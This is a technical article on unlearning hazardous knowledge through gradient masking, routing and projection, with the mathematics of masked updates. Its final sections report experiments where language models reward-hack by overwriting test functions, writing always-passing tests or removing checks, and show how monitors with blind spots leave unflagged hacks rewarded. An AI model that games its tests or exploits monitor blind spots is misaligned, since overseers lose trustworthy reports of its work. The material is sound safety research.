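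To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, they estimated how many Spanish tokens (words or parts of words) an ordinary model would need to train on to predict Spanish as well as the masked model did after deletion. With 20% of the Spanish data unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but, after deletion, predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage was therefore about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, since the model learns in the ordinary way from any examples the filter misses. The masked model's leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

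To find the cause, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with complete labels, switched off all the masks, and compared the size of each test story's gradient with the size of the parameters it would update. Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved parameters, and English stories mainly updated the others, as absorption predicts even without masks. But the other parameters received only slightly larger updates from English than from Spanish. Gradient size alone therefore doesn't explain the low leakage, and the direction of the updates probably matters too. The leakage figures are stronger evidence, because they measure what the network kept after training with missing labels.

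Spanish and English have few words in common, so they are easier to separate than most subjects. In the second test, Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They compared the method with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, the percentage by which one could cut the compute of an ordinary training run and still reach the same loss.

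| Compute penalty | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (higher is better) | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The penalties for filtering are negative on general knowledge because the filtered models trained on more general articles in the time saved. Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The differences on biology are small, though, because all three methods removed nearly all of it by this measure.

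Removing knowledge from a model is of little use if a user can easily restore it. Shilov and colleagues trained each model further on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 350 steps after either Selective Gradient Masking or the strict filter, and 325 after the weak filter. It took only 50 after representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a finished model to corrupt its internal response to the unwanted data.

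Part of this resistance could have come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge matched the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the removal was probably superficial.

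*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same advantage with missing labels in a larger model. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate removable module for each of several subjects. With only half the data labeled, an 800-million-parameter GRAM model performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data performed as well as an ordinary model does after 85%. With complete labels, a simpler approach worked about as well as GRAM. It trains the main network on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject.

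### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

All these methods have to begin before the model has learned the unwanted material. The 2024 paper reports a failed attempt to adapt its procedure to finished models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports partial success with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

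Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer. These start as copies of the existing experts that the model uses much more often for hazardous text than for general text, and REX scales down the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs without them and updates only the old ones. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

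Jin and colleagues measured hazardous biology knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models. In every case, "fine-tuning" means the same further training on general instructions, with life-science material removed.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted, no RMU | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
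| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Both | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Both, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Both, then fine-tuning with the experts put back and deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deleting the new experts removes only part of the knowledge, because much of it remains in parameters that the relocation left unchanged or only partly cleared. But the location does matter. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts before RMU lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. In Qwen3.5, putting the new experts back after RMU raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

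The last row of the table shows how well the removal survives the developer's own fine-tuning. The developer puts the experts back for the fine-tuning, where they absorb much of what the model relearns, and deletes them again before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the experts to put back, so the row above better indicates what would happen if that person fine-tuned it. Even in that row, the scores are about 16 points lower than with RMU alone.

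Masks are only part of REX, which also uses new loss terms and RMU. In Intern-S2, the score after deletion was 68.4% with gradient masks but without the router losses or switching off the new experts on general text, compared with 64.3% for the full relocation.

### What separation costs

A commenter in the forum discussion of *Gradient Routing* objected that earlier attempts to train networks in separate modules had never caught on, because a combined network can share its parameters optimally. Another doubted that the efficiency loss from such techniques could ever be less than tenfold. According to the forum post itself, the approach was most likely to fail by being too costly.

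The authors replied that their 2024 version did hurt performance a lot, and that masking the gradients of parameters instead of unit outputs should help. *Selective Modularity*, a later research agenda, explains why. If a mask blocks the gradient at a layer's output, the updates to earlier layers don't reflect their effect through that layer. Masking parameter gradients only limits which parameters change. The agenda also recommends sometimes training the network with the region already deleted, as Selective Gradient Masking does.

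The Wikipedia experiments support this reply. The final model from the 2024 version was only about as good as the weakly filtered model was after 20% of its training, whereas the new version had a penalty of about 5% on general knowledge. In Roland and colleagues' tests on children's stories, GRAM did as well on the main topics as an ordinary model 94% of the way through training, compared with 96% for filtering. When they split a fixed share of the data among 4 to 20 removable topics, the figure was around 88%. On web text and scientific papers, GRAM stayed close to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, the largest they tested. GRAM can also take less training compute overall, because a developer who wants five versions of a model with different abilities needs five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM.

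The routed ability itself may be weakened more. Before deletion, the standard version of Selective Gradient Masking had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so it would make a poor biology assistant even for users allowed to use the full model. A looser version, with a larger reserved region and some parameters open to all data, cut this penalty to 30%. But deletion then removed less of the biology ability, leaving a penalty of 88% instead of 99%.

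Performance on related subjects also falls, as the 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment shows. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of academic knowledge from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health questions accounted for more than half of the loss on this test. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge. They expect routing to make this trade-off less severe but not eliminate it.

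## Which masks and projections have an equivalent loss

A mask or a projection multiplies the gradient by a matrix. If that matrix stays the same throughout training, the network trains almost as it would on an ordinary loss. If the matrix varies with the data or the parameters, the update is usually no longer the exact gradient of any function, though there is often still some function that decreases during training. Training may also solve a constrained problem, lowering one loss while keeping some other function of the parameters fixed.

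### Fixed masks and projections

Suppose a mask multiplies the gradient for parameter i by a constant mᵢ. Entry (i, j) of the derivative matrix is then mᵢ ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, and entry (j, i) is the same second derivative times mⱼ. An exact potential requires these entries to be equal, so either mᵢ = mⱼ or the second derivative is zero. A mask of zeros and ones therefore has an exact potential only if the loss is a function of the trained parameters plus a function of the masked ones. Neural network losses rarely have this form, because the parameters in one layer change the effect of those in the next.

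This failure hardly matters in practice because the masked parameters never move, as with the frozen b in ½(a − b)². Training is gradient descent on an ordinary loss, L(T, M₀), where T is the trained parameters and M₀ is the starting values of the masked ones. The reachable settings form a flat slice of parameter space. Developers use this kind of mask when they freeze some layers of a finished model and train the rest.

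A fixed projection is a mask of zeros and ones in rotated coordinates. For the loss ½(a² + 4b²), removing the gradient's component along the direction in which a and b increase equally changes the gradient from (a, 4b) to ½(a − 4b, 4b − a). The off-diagonal entries of the new vector's derivative matrix are −2 and −½. Because they differ, the vector is not the gradient of any loss over a and b. But the updates never change a + b, so training from (3, 0) stays on the line a + b = 3 and ends at (2.4, 0.6), where the original loss is lowest on that line.

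This is the gradient projection method that Rosen developed for problems with linear constraints. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives it by finding the steepest downhill direction that respects the constraints, which is given by the projected gradient. Since the slice is flat, steps of any size stay on it. The original loss L is also a descent function. It falls at the rate |P∇L|², where P is the projection matrix, and this rate is zero only where training stops.

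These results assume plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size, which can undo a projection. If the projection removes the direction (1, 2), it leaves a multiple of (2, −1). Adam's first step turns this into a multiple of (1, −1), which again has a component along (1, 2). Applying the projection after Adam's rescaling avoids the problem. Adam can also cancel a mask that changes the overall scale of a parameter's gradients. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* therefore estimates gradient sizes from the unmasked gradients.

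Factors that vary with the parameters can fail the symmetry test, just as constant ones can. *Beyond scalar losses* (2026) gives an example from image segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture. The model's update divides each pixel's gradient by the probability the model gives to that pixel's correct label. The loss depends on sums over all pixels, so each pixel's gradient depends on the other pixels. The two cross-derivatives for a pair of pixels differ only in these divisors, so they are unequal whenever the model gives the two correct labels different probabilities. The paper concludes that no loss on the model's outputs has this update as its gradient.

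### Masks that depend on the data

A mask that treats all parameters alike but varies between examples only changes each example's weight. On a fixed dataset, the masked gradient is the gradient of a weighted loss.

In reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data, even this kind of weighting can remove the potential. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, studies updates that subtract the average reward from each sample's reward and divide by the number of steps the sample took. Let J be the expected reward, H the expected value of one over the length, and K the expected value of the reward over the length. The expected update is

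∇K − J∇H.

Its cross-derivatives differ by a combination of ∇J and ∇H that is zero only where the two gradients are parallel, so it has an exact potential only if they are parallel everywhere.

The update can also lower the expected reward. In Schwab's example, 10% of a model's samples are failures that take 100 steps, 10% are successes that take one step, and 80% are successes that take 100 steps. Each short success gets 100 times the weight of a long one. Training makes short successes more likely, but it takes so much probability from long successes that failures become more likely too. Subtracting K/H instead of J changes the update to H∇(K/H). Because the positive factor H varies with the parameters, this update may not be the gradient of any function, but K/H, a success rate that gives short samples more weight, rises until training stops.

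Gradient routing treats parameters differently as well as examples. Let R be the parameters the developer will keep and F the ones to be deleted. Let L₁ be the loss on unflagged data, which updates both blocks, and L₂ the loss on flagged data, which updates only F. The gradient field is

(∂L₁/∂R, ∂L₁/∂F + ∂L₂/∂F).

Differentiating the first component with respect to F gives ∂²L₁/∂R∂F. Differentiating the second with respect to R gives the same term plus ∂²L₂/∂R∂F. An exact potential exists only if these two derivatives are equal, so ∂²L₂/∂R∂F must be zero everywhere. L₂ then has the form g(R) + h(F), and the potential is L₁ + h(F).

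If the mask multiplies the flagged gradient by ρ for R and by φ for F, the mismatch is (φ − ρ) ∂²L₂/∂R∂F. It disappears when the factors are equal, because the mask then only reweights the data. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* uses factors of 0 and 2, which makes the mismatch twice as large as with factors of 0 and 1.

The condition also depends on which parameters are used in the prediction. If flagged data ran through F alone, L₂ would not depend on R, and L₁ + L₂ would be an exact potential. In the Selective Gradient Masking of Shilov and colleagues, running retain data without F is also an ordinary change of loss, and only the masking on flagged data can leave the update without a potential.

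The original masks of Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the outputs of units, which can leave the update without an equivalent loss. Suppose the output is u + v, the target is t, and the mask blocks the gradient through v. The squared error ½(u + v − t)² then gives the update (u + v − t)∇u. Its cross-derivatives for parameters i and j differ by ∂ᵢu ∂ⱼv − ∂ⱼu ∂ᵢv, where ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to parameter i. This difference can be nonzero even if the mask leaves both parameters free to learn. In that case, freezing the masked parameters does not make the update the gradient of a loss.

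### Routing as a game between two blocks

A routed update is also a game in which one player adjusts R to lower L₁ and the other adjusts F to lower L₁ + L₂. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, analyse games in which each player controls some of the parameters and all players follow the gradients of their own losses at once. Goldstein and colleagues describe their image generation method, which blocks a gradient, as a two-player game of this kind.

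The symmetry test also applies to a game's derivative matrix, and even directly opposed losses can pass it. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, one player minimises x² + y² by changing x, and the other minimises −(x² + y²) by changing y. Neither player's choice affects the other's gradient, so the game has a potential, x² − y². With opposed losses, any interaction between the two players' variables would remove the potential.

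Suppose a network outputs R + F on all data, but its output should be 1 on unflagged data and 3 on flagged data:

L₁ = ½(R + F − 1)²,  L₂ = ½(R + F − 3)².

Here ∂²L₂/∂R∂F is 1, so no exact potential exists. With s = R + F, the routed update changes R at the rate 1 − s and F at the rate 4 − 2s. R stops moving only at s = 1 and F only at s = 2, so there is no stationary point. The sum s changes at the rate 5 − 3s and settles at 5/3, where R keeps falling and F keeps rising, each at a rate of 2/3.

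Ordinary descent on L₁ + L₂ would stop at s = 2. Under routing, the output also appears to settle, but the parameters keep drifting apart. Starting from (0, 0), after 10 units of time R is about −6.1 and F is about 7.8. If the developer then deleted F, the output would fall from 1.67 to −6.1, far from 1, the value that fits the unflagged data.

Balduzzi and colleagues also mention an older and looser definition of a potential game, which allows a different positive constant for each player's gradient. This corresponds to a constant metric. In the two-block example, halving F's gradient gives the field (s − 1, s − 2), which is the gradient of

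½(R + F − 1)² − F.

This function decreases along every path of the routed update, so it is a descent function. But it has no minimum, and training keeps lowering it indefinitely as F grows.

Some routed updates have no descent function. If L₁ = RF and L₂ = −2RF, then R moves at the rate −F and F at the rate R, which is the circling field (−b, a) again. This is the standard example of cycling in Balduzzi and colleagues' paper, rewritten as a mask. Most losses used in practice have a lower bound and these do not, but the example shows that a data-dependent mask does not guarantee progress on any fixed function.

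In the drifting example, adding ½(R − 1)² to R's loss can stop the drift. This term trains R on its own, and is the loss on unflagged data after the developer deletes F. Training then has a stationary point at R = 0 and F = 2, and returns to it from any nearby setting. The cross-derivatives do not change, so the update still has no exact potential. But adding the same term to the descent function above gives that function a minimum at the new stationary point.

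The network that remains after deletion now outputs 0, which is better than −6.1 but still short of 1. If the added term has weight w, R settles at 1 − 1/w and F at 1 + 1/w, so a weight of 10 leaves an output of 0.9. Selective Gradient Masking trains the remaining network directly in this way. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* also does this, using a separate set of tasks where the unwanted behaviour is impossible, because training would otherwise not directly optimise the model that remains after deletion.

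The drift arises because no value of R + F suits both kinds of data. If one parameter setting minimises both L₁ and L₂, every gradient is zero there, so neither the routed nor the ordinary update changes the parameters. A large network that can distinguish flagged from unflagged inputs may well have such a setting, but routed training need not converge to it. For example, L₁ = ½(R + F)² and L₂ = ½(3R + F)² are both zero at the origin. Routed training moves away from the origin for almost every starting point, while ordinary descent on L₁ + L₂ converges to it.

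### Projection away from another task's gradient

A developer who trains a model on a new task often wants to preserve its performance on an old one. Let g₁ be the gradient of the new task's loss L₁ and g₂ the gradient of the old task's loss L₂. Projecting g₁ away from g₂ gives

g₁ − (g₁·g₂/|g₂|²) g₂.

This vector is perpendicular to g₂, so a very small step along it leaves L₂ unchanged, while L₁ falls at a rate equal to the vector's squared length. Training with this projection always on therefore descends L₁ along a level set of L₂, the set of parameter settings where L₂ has its starting value. This level set replaces the flat slice in the earlier cases.

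For example, let L₁ = a and L₂ = ½(a² + b²). Projecting the gradient of L₁ onto the level sets of L₂ gives (b², −ab)/(a² + b²). The cross-derivatives of this projected gradient differ by b/(a² + b²), so it is not the gradient of any loss on the plane. But the level sets of L₂ are circles, and on each circle the update is ordinary minimisation of a. From (0, 1), the parameters move along the unit circle to (−1, 0), where a is lowest.

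Real steps are finite, so they leave a curved level set. In the example, a step of size 0.1 from (0, 1) leads to (−0.1, 1), which raises L₂ from 0.5 to 0.505. *Adjoint-Based Enforcement of State Constraints in PDE Optimization Problems* (2023) shows that, in general, each step adds an error proportional to the square of the step size. If L₂ is convex, these errors can only raise it, so they accumulate. A common remedy is to add a corrective step back towards the level set. *The Riemannian Landing Method* (2026) traces this idea to Yamashita's 1980 work, and *Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025) describes a version for neural networks.

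Language models often lose some general ability when developers train them to be safer. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use projection to address this. Their method computes gradients on small sets of general data and removes from each safety gradient any part that lies in their span. They prove that the result is the direction of steepest descent for the safety loss among those that leave the general losses unchanged to first order. They stress that this result is local and covers only the chosen losses, so it does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities.

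To save computing time, the method recalculates the general gradients only every few steps. If it never recalculated them, the projection would stay fixed, and training would remain on a flat slice that touches the level set only at the starting point. Sun and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that initially answered 3.33% of the questions on a factual-knowledge test correctly. Safety training without a projection reduced this to 1.57%, and training with a fixed projection reduced it to 1.50%. Recalculating every ten steps gave 2.91%, and every five steps gave 3.35%. These percentages are all small, and on a broader multiple-choice test the fixed projection scored higher than the one recalculated every five steps, 74.93% to 72.79%. The factual results are consistent with the geometry, but the experiment does not show that frequent recalculation always preserves more.

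### Projection only when gradients conflict

Projecting at every step also removes the part of g₁ that would have improved the old task. Many methods therefore project only when the gradients conflict, meaning that g₁·g₂ is negative and a step along −g₁ would raise L₂.

Projecting only when the gradients conflict no longer keeps training on one level set of L₂. With the same two losses, if training descends L₁ alone from (1, 1), the parameters first move straight to (0, 1), and L₂ falls from 1 to ½. The gradients then start to conflict, and the parameters follow the unit circle to (−1, 0). An always-on projection would have kept them on the circle through (1, 1), ending at about (−1.41, 0). L₂ can fall but never rise, so the limit on it tightens during training. L₁ remains a descent function, but the level set of L₂ on which training ends depends on the path.

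The best-known method of this kind is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". Yu, Kumar and colleagues designed it to train one network on several tasks at once (*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, 2020). When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes the part of each that lies along the other, then adds the results. Otherwise, it adds the original gradients.

With two tasks, each loss falls under PCGrad. Let ψ be the angle between the gradients during a conflict. The projected g₂ is at right angles to g₁, so only the projected g₁ affects L₁, which falls at the rate |g₁|² sin²ψ. Likewise, L₂ falls at the rate |g₂|² sin²ψ. L₁ + L₂ is therefore a descent function, but it need not be an exact potential. In the example with circles, no exact potential exists, because where a is negative, the cross-derivatives of the PCGrad update differ by b/(a² + b²), as they do with the always-on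 projection.

Training with PCGrad can stop early if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the projections then remove both of them. Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the sum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. With a single parameter, conflicting gradients are always exactly opposed. If the losses are ½θ² and ½(θ − 1)², a run that starts at 0.1 never moves, although the sum is lowest at 0.5. Yu and colleagues argue that exact opposition is unlikely in practice, because training uses noisy gradients in many dimensions.

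*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear optimisation objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general. With three or more tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient away from the others one at a time, in random order, so a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) gives an example with the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1). Every nonzero step raises at least one of the losses, so a rule that let no loss rise would stop. PCGrad's combined gradient is (0.6, 0) on average, and following it raises the third loss.

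*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a variant that repeats the projections until no conflict remains, but notes that the result still depends on the task order.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) uses a different variant to keep a language model safe while a user trains it on a new task. The two gradients conflicted in a large fraction of training steps. At each conflict, the method projects only one of them, chosen at random, so that the update does not shrink too much and consistently favors neither goal. This protects the individual losses less than PCGrad. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 1), projecting the first gives a sum of (−1.8, 1.4), which raises the first loss. Projecting the second gives (1, 1), which raises the second loss. Averaged over the random choice, though, the sum of the two losses still falls.

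### Gating by gradient similarity

A developer may care about only one of the two losses and use the other to speed up learning. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) add the gradient of an auxiliary loss to that of the main loss only when the angle between the two gradients is at most 90 degrees. In another version, they multiply the auxiliary gradient by the cosine of that angle and drop it when the cosine is negative.

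Du and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, training converges to a stationary point of the main loss. The part of the update that comes from the main loss always lowers that loss, and the gate admits an auxiliary update only if the auxiliary update does not raise it. The main loss is therefore a descent function, even if the auxiliary update is not the gradient of anything, as in Q-learning. The theorem does not guarantee faster training, and Du and colleagues construct an example where the auxiliary loss slows training down.

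They also show that the combined update need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has two parameters, x and y, and a main loss of kx, where k is a nonzero constant. The auxiliary loss is also kx inside the square where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, and it is zero elsewhere. The combined update is (2k, 0) inside the square and (k, 0) outside. They integrate it from (0, 0) to (2, 2) along two routes. Going up and then right avoids the square and gives 2k, while going right and then up crosses it and gives 3k, so they conclude that the combined update is not a gradient.

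The conclusion is correct, but the gate has no effect in this example. The two gradients never conflict, so the gate never closes. The totals differ because the calculation omits the auxiliary loss's jumps at the edges of the square. If both losses were smooth, adding their gradients without a gate would always give the gradient of the summed loss.

The gate can cause the problem by itself, even when both losses are smooth. Suppose the main loss is x and the auxiliary loss is ½x² + y. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (x, 1), whose dot product is x, so the gate is open when x is positive and closed when x is negative. The combined gradient is (1 + x, 1) when the gate is open and (1, 0) when it is closed. We can integrate it counterclockwise around the rectangle with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The bottom and top edges cancel, the right edge contributes 1, and the left edge contributes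 0. The integral is therefore 1 rather than 0, so the combined gradient has no exact potential.

Applying the symmetry test only where the field is smooth would miss this, because the field is a gradient on each side of the line x = 0 and the mismatch lies entirely on the line. The version that multiplies by the cosine has no jump, but it fails the test everywhere on the open side because the cosine changes with x.

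### Allowed directions that fit no surface

An always-on projection keeps training on a surface if the direction it removes is the gradient of a fixed function. At every parameter setting, the projection removes one direction d and leaves only the directions at right angles to it. With three parameters, the allowed directions at each setting form a small plane. For some choices of d, these planes do not join up into surfaces.

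Frobenius's theorem gives the condition for the planes to join up. Suppose a run moves a little way along one allowed direction, then along another, then back along the first and back along the second. It may not return exactly to its starting point, but the leftover displacement must always be an allowed direction, to leading order. In three dimensions this means that d·(∇×d) = 0 everywhere, where ∇×d is the curl of d. With two parameters the condition always holds, because the single allowed direction at each point traces out a curve.

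The condition fails, for example, when the parameters are (x, y, z) and d = (−y, 0, 1). The curl of d is (0, 0, 1), so d·(∇×d) is 1 everywhere. The projection allows a step if the change in z is y times the change in x. Starting at the origin, a run can raise y to 1, then raise x to 1, which also raises z to 1. It can then lower y to 0, and finally lower x to 0, which leaves z unchanged. Every step is allowed, but the run ends at (0, 0, 1), displaced from the origin in the direction that the projection forbids there. Longer sequences of allowed steps can reach any point in the space, so no surface confines them.

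Projected descent would not find this route. If the loss is ½(z − 1)², its gradient at the origin points entirely along d, so the projection removes all of it and training stops at once. Allowed steps could have brought the loss to zero, so the stopping point is not the minimum of the loss over the settings that allowed steps can reach. The original loss is still a descent function, since a projection never makes it rise.

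Projecting away from the gradients of several fixed losses passes the test wherever those gradients are independent, because the allowed steps keep all the losses constant. Projecting away from a gradient times a varying factor also passes, even if the product is not itself the gradient of any function. For example, projecting away from Schwab's update H∇(K/H) would keep K/H constant. His length-normalised update ∇K − J∇H does not always pass. With three parameters, it passes only if the gradients of J, H and K lie in one plane at every point.

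### The interventions compared

The table gives results for plain gradient descent with very small steps. "Not in general" means that a potential exists for some losses, but a counterexample shows that it doesn't exist for all of them.

| Intervention | Exact potential | Descent function | Equivalent constrained problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask of zeros and ones | Only if the loss splits into a function of the trained parameters plus a function of the masked ones | Original loss | Minimise the loss with the masked parameters at their starting values |
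| Fixed projection | Only if the loss splits in the same way between the kept and removed directions | Original loss | Minimise the loss on a flat slice through the starting point |
| Data-dependent mask on R and F | Only if L₂ is a function of R plus a function of F | Not always, as the circling example shows | None in general; R and F lower different losses |
| Projection away from g₂, always on | Not in general | L₁ | Minimise L₁ on the starting level set of L₂ |
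| Projection of g₁ only under conflict | Not in general | L₁ | None fixed in advance; L₂ can fall but not rise |
| PCGrad with two tasks | Not in general | L₁ + L₂ | None in general |
| Gating by gradient similarity | Not in general | Main loss | None in general |
| Projection that fails the Frobenius condition | Not in general | Original loss | None; the allowed directions form no surface |

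## Whether a reward penalty could do the same work

A developer may have a monitor, a classifier that flags some of a model's bad answers and misses others. The developer can add a reward penalty for flagged answers, or leave the reward alone and use routing, where the flags determine which parameters each answer updates. A penalty is usually simpler, so routing is worthwhile only if it leads to a different result. The two approaches differ mostly in how training treats the bad answers the monitor misses.

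### Shaping rewards and penalties

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding "potential-based" shaping rewards does not change which policies are best. The developer picks any function Φ of the environment's states and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount. The model gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, when rewards count γ times as much, so the two terms cancel. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. A policy cannot affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount.

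Shaping can still speed up learning by rewarding progress early. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other bonus that depends only on the move changes the best policy in some environment.

When a language model answers a prompt, the prompt is the starting state and the finished answer is the end state. A potential-based term therefore adds the same amount to every answer to a given prompt. A penalty on flagged answers has to differ between flagged and unflagged answers, so it cannot be potential-based. It works by changing which policy is best, so the monitor's mistakes can change the best policy too.

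Suppose a model can attempt a task honestly, for an average reward of 0.4, or use one of two hacks that each earn 1. A monitor flags one hack and misses the other. With a penalty of 1, the flagged hack earns 0 and the unflagged hack earns the most. Raising the penalty to 100 doesn't change this, because the unflagged hack still earns 1.

Monitors also flag honest answers by mistake. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that tested its code. Passing the tests earned a reward of 3, compiling earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. In one experiment, they simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and erred at random. A hack then earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35%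 of the time and was falsely flagged 10% of the time, so it earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

For a monitor that is right 70% of the time, the same arithmetic gives 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so hacking would earn a higher reward. But random mistakes have no pattern for a model to exploit. In these experiments, the simulated monitors prevented hacking as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

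### Dropping flagged samples

A developer can drop flagged samples from training instead of penalising them. This looks like a way of keeping the monitor out of the reward, but it is still a change of reward. The policy gradient can weight each sample's direction by r − b, where r is the sample's reward and b is a baseline, a reference value that training subtracts to reduce noise. Dropping a sample sets its weight to zero. With a fixed b, the expected update is

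E[ (1 − M(x)) (r(x) − b) ∇log π(x) ],

where M(x) is 1 if the monitor flags answer x and 0 otherwise. This is the policy gradient for a reward of 0 on flagged answers and r − b on the rest. If M and r depend only on the answer, dropping samples is equivalent to a reward on behaviour, the most demanding of the four senses of rewriting.

Adding b to every reward does not change the expected policy gradient, so dropping a flagged sample is also the same as lowering its reward from r to b, a penalty of r − b. With b = 0.5 in the example above, honest attempts get an average weight of −0.1, the flagged hack gets 0 and the unflagged hack gets 0.5. A penalty of 1 with the same baseline would give the flagged hack a weight of −0.5. Dropping flagged hacks only stops their reinforcement, while a penalty can push the model away from them, but both methods still reinforce the unflagged hack.

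In practice the baseline usually moves during training. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as b. Suppose the developer averages over unflagged answers only. For a single prompt, let U be the probability of an unflagged answer and K the expected value of (1 − M)r, so that b = K/U. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected update is

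∇K − (K/U)∇U = U∇(K/U).

This has the same form as Schwab's corrected update for samples of different lengths, so K/U, the average reward among unflagged answers, rises until training stops. If the model attempts the task honestly 80% of the time and uses each hack 10%, K/U is 0.42/0.9, or about 0.47. K/U can approach 1 only if the unflagged hack replaces honest attempts.

### GRAFT

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues test whether routing does better than a penalty when the monitor has a systematic blind spot. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a trained language model and adds two small sets of units, called adapters, to every layer. The developer will later delete the "forget" adapter, F, and keep the "retain" adapter, R. Both are active while the model writes its answers. Answers that the monitor flags update only F, with twice the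 usual weight, and all other answers update both adapters.

The doubling is meant to stop the flag from acting as a reward. If flagged answers updated only half of the trainable parameters at normal strength, training would reinforce them less than unflagged answers, and the model could come to prefer hacks that the monitor misses. The factor of 2 compensates for this when the adapters are the same size.

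The type of adapter also matters. LoRA, a common type, adds a trainable matrix to an existing weight matrix. Two unrestricted matrices added to the same weights would get identical gradients from every unflagged answer, like R and F in a network that outputs R + F. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well, so they gave each adapter its own hidden units.

R also needs training with F switched off, as the two-block game in the previous section showed. In GRAFT, this "anchor" training uses a separate environment that does not allow hacks.

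### A penalty and routing on the same task

Ward and colleagues compared methods on Qwen3-8B, using an environment from *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model gets a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using each number once. It returns a solution and the code that tests it, and it earns the full reward if the solution passes that test. The model can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the check that each number appears once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor flags only tests that always pass.

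A legitimate solution and one with the check removed both earn the full reward and raise no flag. Any new reward that the developer computes from only the original reward and the flag is therefore the same for both, so no choice of penalty can make training favor the legitimate solution.

With a penalty, the model stopped writing tests that always pass, but it removed the check in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who knew only about the flagged hack might have concluded that the model did not cheat.

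With GRAFT, the full model wrote tests that always pass in up to 38% of its answers. After F was deleted, the total hack rate was 1.6%, with a standard error of 0.4 over eight seeds. The starting model's rate was 4.7%, because earlier supervised training had primed it to hack occasionally. In a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the GRAFT model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model. This was about as good as the best of the other methods, which had three seeds each.

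Without routing, the same set-up updated both adapters on every answer and still deleted F at the end. It solved as many problems as GRAFT but hacked about 22% of the time, so deletion and anchor training alone do not explain the result. Anchor training made no significant difference on this task. Without it, GRAFT hacked 0.4% of the time, also with a standard error of 0.4.

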